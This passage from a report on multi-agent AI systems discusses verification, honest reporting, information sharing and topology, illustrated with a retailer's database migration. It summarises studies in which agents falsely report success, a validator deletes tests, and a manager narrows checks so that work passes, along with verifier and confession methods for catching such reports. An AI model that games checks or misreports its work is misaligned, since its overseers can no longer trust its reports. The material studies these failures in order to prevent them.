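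The theories are still useful as a warning about what might go wrong. The retailer can count the records without knowing whether its subagents want anything, but the answer affects which checks it can rely on over time. A subagent acting from a fixed habit won't adapt to a new check, whereas one with a goal of its own might supply a faked log once it expects the orchestrator to read one.

### Agents seldom check each other's claims

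In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (October 2026), Shekkizhar and colleagues analysed more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios and found no case in which an agent fetched a document again or went back to a source to check a peer's factual claim. Agents occasionally repeated a calculation, but they took statements about files, tools and events on trust.

The agents in this study represent different principals, so the results don't transfer directly to one organisation. However, four of the eight scenario families, with 374 of the 488 scenarios, are cooperative. The closest to the retailer are probably the customer-service cases, where a coordinator collects records from colleagues and updates a database, and the "evolving enterprise" cases, where specialists gradually join a group that answers data requests. The legal cases, where a lead agent drafts documents with specialists on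 the same matter, are also fairly close. But each agent had an isolated workspace, so a lead often couldn't open a peer's document and would have had to ask to see it. An organisation that owns all the agents could make checking easier by giving its orchestrator direct access to the sources, though the study gives no reason to expect agents to check unprompted.

Several other failures in the study produced false reports:

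- **Filing too early.** Lead agents often submitted the final result before a peer had replied, and did so more often in larger teams.
- **False "not provided" statements.** In one legal case, the lead wrote that it hadn't reviewed an expert's report because nobody had provided it. A peer had the report, and the lead had never contacted that peer.
- **Altered scope.** Agents dropped, narrowed or broadened conditions such as price ceilings and approval requirements when they delegated work.
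- **False consensus.** One agent could reach the web through a command line, but concluded that it had no access because its browsing tool had refused two requests. The other agents accepted this, and the group gave up on a question it could have answered.

Some agents noticed a contradiction but didn't act on it. In a simulated security incident, an analyst found that the lead had isolated the wrong computer and objected. The analyst still entered the wrong computer in the form, although its written account named the right one.

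Agents carried out checks when the procedure required them. In one scenario, a release agent had to compare a trainer's model with a reference before approving it. It rejected the first version because the outputs differed, and approved a later one whose outputs matched exactly. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that without such built-in checks, a group is only as reliable as its least reliable member. They relied partly on automated analysis of the transcripts, so they may have missed an exception, and they make no claims about how often each failure occurs. An owner should still build checking into the workflow rather than rely on an agent to start it.

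### What each check costs and what it misses

| Check | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Read the attached evidence | Low | Evidence that is fake or about something else |
| Run the tests again | Low, once the tests exist | Anything the tests don't cover |
| Go back to the source | One or more tool calls per claim | Errors in the source; facts the report leaves out |
| Use a separate verifier | Often high, because another agent reads the record | Mistakes that the verifier shares |
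| Audit a random sample | High per report, low overall | Most individual false reports |

Attached evidence can be genuine and still not support the claim. One agent in the study by Yang and colleagues reported that its fix was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result was for the previous version of the software. Another relied on a test that used a stand-in for the real program when it assured the user that a plugin would start without hanging. The plugin hung at the next attempt. The orchestrator should therefore check what the evidence is about. For example, an import log might correctly show 200,000 accepted records, but the subagent might have loaded them into the supplier's test database.

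Rerunning the tests works as a check only if the worker can't choose or change them. In one Reboot run, a validator removed 21 tests that it should have updated, and a person had to correct it. Even work that passed every known test failed up to 38% of the hidden ones. An owner can therefore keep some tests hidden from the worker.

Checking the source is often the most efficient way to verify a report. The orchestrator can count the records in the new database itself, or open the 2016 manual at the page on status code 9. These checks can confirm the report's claims but don't reveal omissions, such as the transfer to Virginia.

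A separate verifier can look for such gaps if it has the whole record. Yang and colleagues built one on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced released model at the time. It compares each claim in a report with the record of the work, using a list of typical faults. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. Given the same material but asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims, the same model caught 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. The verifier did much better with specific instructions, like the code reviewers that overlook cheating unless they know what to look for.

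This verifier also wrongly flagged about 2.2% of the sound claims. The reports averaged almost six claims, so if the errors were independent, roughly one entirely honest report in eight would trigger a false alarm. Someone has to investigate these alarms, which adds to the work of checking.

The signals that mislead other readers can also mislead a verifier. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines agents that carry out tasks in simulated personal apps. Among agents that explicitly signalled completion, false success accounted for 76% of failures. Some had only read information in the apps, without changing anything, before claiming to be finished. Language models acting as judges took a long, complex series of actions as a sign of success. A simpler program that used the sequence of actions to separate true from false success scored 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.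 For the retailer, an equivalent check would be whether the subagent ever wrote to the new database.

Random audits are better for estimating how often the agents are wrong than for catching a particular false report. If a person thoroughly inspects two of ten reports, chosen at random, any particular false one has only a 20% chance of being among them. But if 50 randomly chosen reports of "done" all prove true, the retailer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 6% are false. Audits deter people because they remember being caught, but a subagent that starts each task with an empty context window won't remember. The results therefore help only if the owner uses them to change the instructions, the checks or the model.

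The retailer could run the easy checks on every report and save the laborious ones for steps it can't undo. It would count every batch, have a verifier examine any data that left the company, and ask an employee to compare 50 customers' old and new records before the old database closes.

### When the checker shares the mistake

All the agents in Reboot, including the validator and the manager, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Copies of one model tend to misread the same instruction in the same way, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent checkers.

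Suppose that, of the ten false reports of "done" among the 90, five come from carelessness and five from a misreading that the verifier shares. The verifier catches 90% of the careless ones but only 20% of the others, so it accepts 4.5 false reports on average. The chance that ten accepted reports are all true is then 58%, compared with 88% for an independent verifier that catches 90% of both kinds. Adding a second copy of the first verifier, which overlooks the same misreadings, raises the 58% only to 61%, while adding the independent verifier raises it to 95%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why adding a different kind of check can help more than adding another copy of the same one.

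One Reboot experiment shows how this can happen. Wang, Paulsen and colleagues had the group translate the largest program in one go instead of in the usual small steps. In the first attempt, the worker called the original C program instead of translating it. The group caught this, but the manager later gave up. After the researchers removed its option to give up, the manager told the validator and the reviewer to check only the tests that already passed. The software that enforced the order of steps accepted this because a validation had taken place. The system then repeated the process with a fresh manager as a double check, and the new manager did the same.

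This is a single program, and none of these studies measured how much the errors of different copies overlap. A model from another company would probably share fewer errors, though perhaps not many fewer, because developers train on much of the same text. Ordinary software is a safer complement. A program that counts records doesn't have to interpret the assignment, although the person who wrote it may have misunderstood what was asked.

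### Training models to admit failures

Developers can also try to make the reports themselves more honest. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a confession is a second output in which the model admits to anything it did wrong in its main answer. Training rewards the confession only for honesty. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by OpenAI researchers, compares the method to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model gets a reward for turning itself in and keeps any reward it earned by misbehaving, so it has no reason to hide anything.

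According to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest*, the tested model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in about 4.4% of cases, averaged over tests that OpenAI designed to provoke misbehaviour. In some tests of cheating, it confessed nearly 90% of the times it broke the rules. The 4.4% seems to be a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If it had misbehaved in a fifth of all cases, it would have failed to confess in 22% of the cases where it misbehaved.

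An orchestrator could ask every subagent for a confession with little extra work, but a subagent can only confess to what it recognises as wrong. The agent that uploaded its changes to the wrong copy of the project would not have confessed to this, because it did not know it had made a mistake.

Other researchers separate honesty from the main task more strictly. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that training a model to confess changes the same weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that it uses for its normal work, which could in theory make that work worse. Its method puts an honest persona into a small set of extra weights that are switched on only for a review after the task. The paper also describes earlier work in which models that learned to admit factual mistakes in simple questions became more willing to admit hidden aims. *MCAIR* looks for signs of a false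 completion report in the model's internal activity, so it doesn't rely on an admission.

It is uncertain how well such training carries over to everyday reports. OpenAI has also trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure in their normal answers. Smyth and colleagues tested three GPT-5.6 models released after OpenAI had introduced this training. When these models left a review incomplete, 48% of their reports claimed to have covered everything, and 94% were misleading if silence about the gap is counted. The study had no untrained versions for comparison, so the models might have done even worse without the training. It also didn't ask the models for separate confessions, so it is unknown whether these would have revealed the unread files.

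## How agents working side by side share what they know

An honest report helps only the agents that receive it. The loyalty subagent found that status code 9 seems to mean a deletion request, but this finding is useful only if it reaches the shop subagent. The loyalty subagent can send it in a direct message, write it in a workspace that both agents read, or pass it through the orchestrator.

### Messages, workspaces and relays

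A direct message is the fastest way to share a finding. The shop subagent reads it at its next step and can stop copying. But no other agent sees the message, and the loyalty subagent has to know where to send it. It has never seen the shop's data, so it has no reason to pick the shop subagent. It could message every agent, but this uses many more tokens as the group grows. If ten agents each send a 300-token update to the other nine, each agent reads 2,700 tokens and the group reads 27,000.

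In long exchanges, an agent may also start to take on its partner's role. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had customer agents negotiate with seller agents over hotel rooms, cars and supplies. With some models, an agent took on its partner's role in up to 70% of conversations, for example when a customer's agent started to talk like the hotel. This typically happened after seven or more turns, and structured responses cut the rate to 9%. The agents had different principals and partly opposed interests, so the rates may not apply to peers in one company. A reviewer that gradually took on the builder's point of view would be a similar problem.

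A common workspace is an older idea. In the 1970s, the speech-recognition program Hearsay-II used a "blackboard", a shared data structure where specialist modules wrote guesses about sounds, words and phrases for other modules to build on. The retailer's version could be a file that lists what each status code means. The loyalty subagent writes its finding there once, without knowing who needs it, and an agent that starts on Thursday can still read it. Agents have to process only the lines they look up. However, an agent learns something only if it checks the file, and the shop subagent may never check, because it took code 9 for an ordinary value.

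If subagents communicate only through the orchestrator, the loyalty subagent puts the finding in its report and the orchestrator decides who else should have it. The orchestrator is in the best position to suspect that other sources use the same code, because it knows about every part of the task. But each fact takes two messages, uses some of the orchestrator's context window, and can get lost or arrive late. If the orchestrator waits for its subagents to finish, as Anthropic's did in 2025, the shop subagent will have copied every record by then.

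In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared direct messages, broadcasts and shared files. They split the data for 30 computing tasks, such as finding the largest number or sorting a list, among 2 to 100 agents. The table shows the percentage of agents that ended with the right answer.

| Model | Direct messages | Broadcast | Shared files |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38.9 | 40.4 | 31.5 |
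| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3 | 14.4 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 10.5 | 4.5 | 9.5 |

No route was best for every model. The paper describes shared files as consistently worse than broadcasts, but in its figures this is true only for DeepSeek. Direct messages used the most tokens with all three models, from 7% more than broadcasts with Qwen3 to almost four times as many with GPT-OSS.

The study didn't test exchange through an orchestrator, but in some groups one agent started collecting everyone's data without being told to. This worked for simple tasks like finding the largest number, but it made the results worse on tasks like sorting, where the collector had to process everything.

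Many failures had little to do with the route. In 37% of the runs that Liu and colleagues classified, agents answered before they had heard from enough peers. In 29%, they had received all the data and still calculated the wrong answer.

### The hidden-profile problem

Groups also fail because their members talk about the wrong things. In a hidden profile, the facts everyone knows favour one option, while the facts only one member knows favour a better one. Suppose the retailer's three subagents have to choose whether to switch the online shop to the new database on Thursday night or Friday morning.

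| Fact | Who knows it | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Few customers shop on Thursday night. | All three | Thursday |
| The supplier's engineers are on duty on Thursday night. | All three | Thursday |
| The shop's backup runs on Thursday night. | Shop subagent | Friday |
| The loyalty scheme locks its records on Thursday night to add points. | Loyalty subagent | Friday |
| Staff who handle complaints are back on Friday morning. | Service subagent | Friday |

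If all the facts count equally, each subagent sees two reasons for Thursday and one for Friday, so all three vote for Thursday. Together, though, they have three reasons for Friday and two for Thursday. Discussion doesn't necessarily help. If the shop subagent mentions the backup, the other two then have two reasons for each day. If everyone mentions the quiet night and the engineers, which all three can confirm, they become more confident in the worse choice.

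Stasser and Titus introduced this problem to psychology in 1985 in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, cite a 2012 meta-analysis of later experiments with people. It found that groups talked considerably more about facts all members had than about facts only one member had, and that they reached the right answer less often than groups in which everyone had all the facts.

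### HiddenBench

Language models have the same problem. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks. In one of them, four agents choose where to evacuate people. One agent knows that the river's water level is just below a bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Only the two facts together rule out the bridge. The other two agents hold a similar pair of facts about a tunnel.

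Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best in groups, at 67.1%. The researchers also tested people on three of the tasks. People chose correctly 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start. On the same tasks, GPT-4.1 improved from 0.8% to 23.3% with discussion, compared with 73.3% when it had all the facts.

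Li and colleagues tested whether agents fail to share facts or fail to use them by making every agent disclose everything it knew in its first message. On 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. The agents could therefore use the facts once they had them. Instructing agents to share all their information helped much less, bringing GPT-4.1 to 46.7% on the three-task set. More discussion didn't reliably help either, since accuracy on those three tasks peaked at 15 rounds and was lower at 20.

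A short procedure did almost as well as full disclosure for GPT-4.1. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and one reason the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarised the strongest evidence and remaining uncertainty before voting. Accuracy rose to 80.0% for GPT-4.1 and 72.7% for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

The size of these gains is uncertain. Gemini-2.5-Flash started at 17.3% on the 18 tasks but scored 55.0% on all 65, so the smaller set was either unusually hard or run differently. The researchers also kept only generated tasks that GPT-4.1 mostly solved with all the facts and mostly failed without them. HiddenBench therefore shows what happens when a group faces a hidden profile, but an organisation can't use it to estimate how often its own agents will face one.

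### When a correct minority can win

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, used a simple model to work out when a few agents with the right answer can convince a group that is almost entirely wrong. The outcome depends on three rates:

- *c* is how often an agent that privately disagrees with the majority gives the majority's answer anyway.
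- *a* is how often an agent that gives way like this also adopts the answer privately.
- γ is the net rate at which agents that state their own view and hear dissent move towards the right answer.

In each round, the correct minority grows or shrinks by the factor

Λ = 1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)γ

Each round, the minority loses a fraction *ca* of its size because some agents give way and then change their minds, and it gains a fraction (1 − *c*)γ because open disagreement makes others reconsider. It grows only if *c*, the fraction of the time that agents hide their disagreement, is below γ/(γ + *a*). If *a* is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, this threshold is about 0.55. With these values, the minority grows by 27% per round when agents hide their disagreement 30% of the time, and shrinks by 28% when they hide it 80% of the time.

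The researchers estimated these rates for nine language models by asking each agent for an answer that no other agent would see, though they don't claim that this answer is what the model really believes. The further *c* was above the threshold, the less groups gained from discussion, both on HiddenBench and on two of the three other sets of tasks. Telling agents to answer honestly lowered *c*, and telling them to value cohesion raised it.

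Models that reason at length before answering disagreed more openly, but they also adopted the majority's answer more readily. They tended to share facts that supported their own choice and withhold facts that pointed to the right answer. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, shared more of the decisive facts and gained more from the discussion.

In a further test, Mansuri and colleagues made agents from four models state their private answers every time. Only GPT-4o-mini improved, because the other three already stated theirs. With newer models, an orchestrator will probably get more from asking agents which facts count against their answers than from a general request to speak up.

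### Choosing who speaks next

A controller outside the discussion can also draw out the missing facts. Babu and colleagues built one that tracks how much the agents agree and whether the latest message contained anything new. If the agents seem confident without new evidence, it asks the one that disagrees most to challenge the leading answer. If the discussion becomes repetitive, it asks the agent that has spoken least for a fact nobody has mentioned. The controller doesn't answer the question itself or have access to the agents' private facts.

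Averaged over 12 models, groups that took fixed turns on HiddenBench were right 26% of the time, compared with 83% for groups with a simple rule-based controller. Removing the controller's requests to agents that had said little reduced accuracy most. The comparison is inexact because the scores with a controller are all multiples of 1/45, which suggests they come from only 45 of the 65 tasks. The method also takes a lot of computation, since the system may try every possible request before choosing one. An orchestrator could use just the less demanding part by tracking which agents have contributed nothing new and asking them for input.

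### What went wrong in 3,211 debates

Hidden-profile tasks are built to make groups fail. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) looked at more ordinary questions from medicine, finance, ethics, programming and other fields. They compared 500 successful debates with 3,211 in which agents exchanged answers over several rounds and still got the question wrong.

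Most successful debates (91%) contained at least one mistake. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%. The largest differences were in how agents dealt with mistakes. Agents agreed too early in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones, and kept a wrong understanding of the question in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones. Some of this difference may come from the labelling, because the language model that labelled the successful debates wasn't given their outcomes, while the one that labelled the failures apparently was. That wouldn't easily explain why reasoning errors were equally common.

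Agents made more errors of agreement in the second round, when they first saw each other's answers. Across six of the question sets, a majority that started out right stayed right about 91% of the time, but one that started out wrong recovered only about a third of the time. A correct minority failed to change the result in 13.5% of debates and succeeded in 5.8%.

Giving agents better evidence reduced failures more than enlarging the group did. On two sets of questions that required combining facts from several documents, giving agents a search tool cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the group from three agents to seven made no significant difference.

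The debates were between open models, some of them very small, rather than agents deployed in workplaces. Pitre and colleagues point out that their data don't cover agents that work together mainly through files, tools or a shared blackboard. Such agents can also go wrong because the information they share is out of date or inconsistent.

### How shared information goes wrong

Suppose the retailer's subagents keep a shared list of customers who asked for deletion. On Tuesday the service subagent reads the list into its context window. On Wednesday the loyalty subagent adds 1,200 names. The service subagent keeps using Tuesday's version, because nothing in its context window shows that the list has changed.

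Subagents can also overwrite each other's edits. If two of them open the list at the same time, add names and save the whole file, whichever saves last erases the names the other added. Programmers usually prevent this with version numbers. The software accepts a change only if the subagent has read the latest version, and otherwise makes it read the list again. The same check can protect actions based on the list, such as loading customers into the new database.

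Two decisions that are each reasonable on their own can still conflict. The orchestrator has a reserve of €600. The loyalty subagent sees that the money is available and orders address corrections for €600. A moment later, the service subagent sees the same figure and spends €600 on files from the archive. Together, the purchases cost €1,200, twice the reserve.

Comparing agents in pairs doesn't always reveal such a clash. When the three subagents each spent €2,500 of the €6,000, any two of them had spent only €5,000 together, so no comparison between two peers would have shown the overspending.

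### Global Coherence

Heng (2026) states in *Global Coherence* that an agent can be sure of acting correctly only if the same action is right in every situation that would look identical to it. If those situations require different actions, more reasoning can't make up for the missing information. When *k* situations are equally plausible and no action is right in more than one of them, the agent can only guess, with at most a 1/*k* chance of being right.

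The shop subagent is in this position with code 9. The code may mark customers who asked for deletion, whose records the subagent mustn't copy, or it may mark something harmless, in which case it should copy the records. The data look the same either way, so if the subagent can only copy the records or leave them out, it has to guess. If it can also set them aside and ask, it has an option that is right in both cases. An organisation can avoid some of these failures by giving agents a safe way to put work on hold while they wait for an answer.

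Heng tested the condition on tasks in which teams had repeatedly changed and reversed a shared setting. A model that saw the last event worked out the current setting in all 40 tasks. When the event was hidden, three histories looked identical, and the model got between 12 and 17 right, about as many as it would by guessing. Longer reasoning, extra reviewers and majority votes didn't significantly improve on chance. Adding one sentence that stated the event brought the score back to 40.

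Information alone didn't keep several agents within a shared limit. In another experiment, a planner, an executor and a verifier were allowed 20 command runs between them. They made about three times as many, though each run had a good reason. Heng's remedy is to make one component responsible for the shared count, in this case the ordinary software around the agents.

| Version | Runs over the limit |
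|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 |
| Team that sees the current count | 4 of 5 |
| Software that keeps the count and refuses the 21st command | 0 of 5 |

The last result is true almost by definition, since the software blocks the 21st command. The more important result is that the teams made as much progress on average as before, though five runs are too few to rule out a modest loss. Heng is the only author and works for a company, Tote AI, so independent tests would be useful.

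Where an existing tool, such as a ledger or a version check, was already the authoritative source of the information, it did as well as Heng's software, so the paper doesn't recommend a new system in every case. Appointing an agent as manager is a weaker solution because the manager, like the other agents, acts on what it happens to see. The team that overspent although it could see the count had both a planner and a verifier.

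### Full histories or separate contexts

Agents could share everything to avoid failures caused by missing information. Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, argued for this in its 2025 essay *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. It reasoned that every action contains decisions that a short message leaves out, so an agent needs the full history of the others' work to avoid contradicting them. Where possible, Cognition preferred a single agent that does the steps in order. The essay gave examples but no measurements. Anthropic takes nearly the opposite view in its guide, which gives separate contexts as the main reason to use subagents.

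The results from HiddenBench support sharing, since forced disclosure nearly eliminated the failures. *Silo-Bench* also supports it, because one GPT-OSS agent with all the data did better than a group of GPT-OSS agents with the data divided among them, at every group size and level of difficulty. But the single agent still had too much to read as the data grew, and it got much worse. On the simplest tasks, its success rate fell from 97% with the data of two agents to 20% with the data of a hundred, while the groups' rate fell from 82% to 10%.

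Other results favour selective sharing. Babu and colleagues also generated travel-planning tasks, on which agents that received every fact but didn't discuss them were right 37% of the time. Agents that started with separate facts reached 50% by taking fixed turns and up to 67% with a controller. Agents given full histories can also reveal private details, as GPT-5-mini did when it received whole conversations. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) argues that the limits that lead people to use several agents often rule out full sharing as well. In one of Heng's tests, a method that selected only the information needed for valid decisions cost 28% as much as sharing every field.

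The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because a history contains both facts and conclusions. Agents seem to benefit from getting each other's facts early, but seeing each other's conclusions early encourages them to agree too soon. Facts are also easy to share when there are few of them, as in the evacuation task, which has only eleven. A coding agent's history can run to many thousands of lines. For long tasks, agents can share the facts that affect others and leave the full history in a file, where a peer can look up the reason for a decision.

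### How the retailer could do it

To choose between Thursday and Friday, the orchestrator should ask each subagent for its preferred time and the facts on both sides before any subagent sees another's answer. The orchestrator then sends them all the combined list of facts, without the votes. Each subagent gives one reason against the leading option and answers again. Here the list alone would probably change the result, since it has three reasons for Friday and two for Thursday.

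The list should keep a fact that only one subagent reported, along with its source, even if the others disagree with it. A later summary could easily leave out such a fact because no other subagent supports it, but in a hidden profile, the facts that decide the question are the ones only one agent knows. If a subagent still disagrees at the end, the orchestrator should pass on that subagent's evidence with the decision.

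This procedure takes several extra messages, so it makes sense for decisions that are hard to undo and depend on facts from several agents. For information that agents use throughout the project, it's more practical to name an owner:

| Shared information | Owner | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| The €6,000 budget | Payment software | It reserves money before each purchase and refuses anything over the limit. |
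| The meaning of code 9 | Loyalty subagent | Only it edits the entry, which gives the source and date. Others send it evidence. |
| The list of deletion requests | Database software | It accepts a change only from a writer that has read the latest version. |
| The time of the switch | Orchestrator | It announces one time, and nobody acts on an earlier proposal. |

Software is a better owner than an agent when the rule is exact, as with the budget. Deciding what code 9 means requires an agent that can weigh evidence. That agent may be wrong, so the others should be able to see where its answer came from. Ownership can also cause delays, for example when the loyalty subagent finishes its work and shuts down, and another agent has to take over its entry.

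The orchestrator can name an owner only once it knows that several agents depend on the same fact. On Monday it could have asked each subagent for a list of the status codes in its source, and code 9 would have appeared on at least two of the lists.

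## Who talks to whom: chains, hierarchies and open networks

The orchestrator can ask three subagents for their status codes and read every answer itself, but it may not have room for the answers from 64. The owner then has to decide which agents can write to which, a pattern called the group's topology. Depending on the topology, the EU rule might reach a subagent directly or through three other agents, any of which could drop it. A warning about code 9 could be dropped in the same way on its way back.

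### Five topologies

| Topology | How a constraint gets down | How a report gets up |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Each agent passes it to the next. | The last agent delivers the result. Earlier findings reach it only if every agent in between passes them on. |
| Hub | The orchestrator sends it to each subagent. | Each subagent reports to the orchestrator. |
| Tree | The orchestrator sends it to team leads, who send it to their workers. | Team leads combine their workers' reports and send the orchestrator a summary. |
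| Converging graph | Each agent at the start needs its own copy. | Several agents send their work to one agent, which merges it. |
| Full mesh | Any agent can send it to all the others. | There is no fixed route, so the group has to settle who writes the result. |

MetaGPT's sequence from product manager to engineers is close to a chain, and the retailer's three subagents form a hub. A hierarchy combines two of these shapes, because assignments branch out from the orchestrator like a tree and reports converge on it.

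### Sixty-four workers

Suppose the retailer also has 64 shops, each with its own customer file, and gives each file to a different subagent. In a full mesh, each subagent could write to the other 63, which makes 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 links. A hub needs only 64 links, one between each subagent and the orchestrator.

A hub concentrates the reading on the orchestrator. If each of 64 subagents sends a 1,500-token report, the orchestrator reads 96,000 tokens, almost half of a 200,000-token context window. A mesh is worse because, if every agent read every other agent's report, each would read 94,500 tokens and the group about six million.

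A tree spreads the reading among agents, so with eight team leads who each manage eight workers, no agent reads more than 12,000 tokens of reports. But each lead must then summarise its workers' 12,000 tokens in 1,500, an average of 188 per worker. Conditions tend to disappear at this step, because models that have to be brief drop them before they drop facts.

### Intent lost at each hand-off

In 1967 the economist Oliver Williamson modelled a similar loss in firms. In his model, each level of a hierarchy carries out only a fraction of what the level above intended. If that fraction is α at every hand-off, αⁿ of the original intent remains after *n* hand-offs. The table assumes that α is 95% and counts hand-offs from the orchestrator down.

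| Arrangement of 64 workers | Links | Reports the orchestrator reads | Hand-offs to each worker | Intent kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 64 | 96,000 tokens | 1 | 95% |
| Tree with 8 leads | 72 | 12,000 tokens | 2 | 90% |
| Tree with 4 managers and 16 leads | 84 | 6,000 tokens | 3 | 86% |

In a chain of 64, the last worker would be left with about 4%. Williamson used the model to explain why firms can't grow without limit. A manager can supervise only so many people, so a larger firm needs more layers, and it loses some control at each layer. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) applies the same idea of economies and diseconomies of size to groups of agents, and proposes weighing the benefits of an extra agent against the drawbacks.

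The 95% is an assumption. For a single constraint like the EU rule, it's easier to treat it as a 5% chance that the rule is lost altogether at each hand-off. On average, three of the 64 workers would lack the rule in the hub, six in the tree with two hand-offs and nine in the tree with three. In a tree, though, the losses come in blocks. If one of the four managers forgets the rule, all 16 workers below that manager lack it too.

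The hub's advantage also depends on the orchestrator writing 64 assignments as carefully as a lead writes eight. If the orchestrator's assignments keep less than 90% of the intent because its context is full, the tree with eight leads does better.

Ordinary software can attach the principal's constraints, word for word, to every assignment at every level, a remedy that Williamson's firms mostly lacked. Worker agents could still misread the constraints, and anything the principal didn't write down still depends on what the agents choose to pass on.

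### Where marked information disappears

*AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) measures such losses directly. Its 900 tasks come from software development, software operations and data engineering. In one set, the researchers gave an agent a unique string, such as the name of a data source, and checked how far the string travelled through the group. The benchmark also measures how often an agent breaks a rule when its peers treat breaking it as normal, how many agents adopt a false statement planted in one of them, and how often private details from one task turn up in the next.

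| Model | Distance the string travelled | Rule broken | False belief adopted | Private details leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.3% | 3.4% | 17.7% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 84.5% | 1.5% | 22.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 94.0% | 0.9% | 20.7% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6% | 10.1% | 40.3% | 4.9% |

Topology explained between 7% and 40% of the variation in how far the string got, depending on the model. With GPT-4.1 mini, the string covered nearly the whole distance in full meshes, 78% of it in trees and 50% in converging graphs. The result for meshes is almost guaranteed, because the agent that has the string can send it directly to every other agent.

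The paper opens with an example of loss in a converging graph, in which three agents prepare software for launch. One agent specifies a verified version of a component, and another specifies a different version. The third merges their work into a complete, valid file that doesn't contain the verified version, and nothing in the file shows that anything is missing.

Mazumder and colleagues tested whether merging itself was the problem by counting how often a single hand-off lost the string. Losses per hand-off were more frequent in converging graphs, where agents had to merge inputs, than in chains: 1.6 times as frequent with Llama and 5.0 times with Qwen. Llama dropped the string often in every kind of graph, while Qwen rarely dropped it. Neither path length nor the average number of inputs explained the difference between converging graphs and chains.

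This suggests that in a hierarchy, reports are at more risk on the way up than constraints are on the way down. But the comparison between trees and converging graphs is rough, because the score depends on the deepest layer the string reached. A tree can apparently get the full score when only one of its branches passed the string on.

There are other reasons for caution. All four models are small or cheap, and larger ones would probably lose less information. The researchers also wrote each task for a particular topology and didn't test it in others. They argue that this matches how people build such groups, and the pattern held when they balanced the tasks by field and difficulty. Still, an agent may have a good reason to leave something out when a task has conflicting inputs, and exact matching counts a paraphrase as a loss.

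The paper suggests that agents at merging points should repeat each constraint they received, but leaves testing this to future work. The retailer could do part of this with a simple program that collects the "deviations" and "open questions" from every worker's report and rejects a team lead's summary if it leaves any of them out.

### How false beliefs spread

The network's structure had much less effect on the spread of planted falsehoods, making a significant difference only with Llama, the weakest model. Even the best model adopted the false statement in 17.7% of responses, so a direct link to every colleague does not protect an agent when a colleague is wrong.

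A larger group is more likely to include an agent that is better informed than the rest, but also one that is persuasive and wrong. Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) studied this trade-off in *Flag Game* with a toy problem. Each agent sees a small piece of a hidden flag and has to pick its country from 28 options. A piece may identify the flag, match several countries or suggest the wrong one. In the main version, agents talk in random pairs and remember the last eight messages they heard.

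With GPT-4o, the share of agents that ended with the right answer peaked in groups of 16 and declined in larger ones. Between 26% and 34% of the groups of four agreed on a wrong answer, depending on how strict the definition of consensus was, but none of the groups of 128 did. Instead, 57% to 60% of the groups of 128 split into camps, compared with 13% to 24% of the groups of four.

Probability explains part of this. Suppose each agent has one piece of evidence, and that 20% of the pieces clearly show the right country and 3% seem to show a rival (both numbers are invented). In a group of four, there's a 41% chance that no agent has a decisive piece. With 16 agents that chance falls to 3%, but there's a 39% chance that at least one agent has a misleading piece. With 64 agents the chance of a misleading piece rises to 86%, and the agents with misleading pieces keep persuading those that have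 no clear evidence.

This does not fully account for the decline. In the simplest version of the researchers' model, average accuracy keeps rising with group size. It peaks, at 32 agents, only when they include the mix of evidence the agents had in each run. They ran each group size 40 times, so the exact peak is uncertain. They also warn against applying the results to groups of agents in real use.

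An agent's place in the sequence of conversations mattered too. In one game with eight agents, Pavlova and Tanaka replaced one agent's piece with a decisive one and kept the order of conversations the same. Three of the agents had started with identical pieces. Replacing the piece of one of them raised the group's accuracy from 25% to 100%, but replacing another's raised it by only 13 points. The first agent's message could reach its peers much sooner. Such replacements had less effect in larger groups. Giving an eighth of the agents a decisive piece improved accuracy by 40% in groups of eight and by about 17% in groups of 128.

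An organisation may prefer a split group to a false consensus. If 40 of the retailer's 64 subagents interpret code 9 as a deletion request and the rest disagree, the split shows that the orchestrator has to look the code up. The orchestrator would have no reason to check if all 64 agreed on the wrong meaning.

### Do groups with an orchestrator do better?

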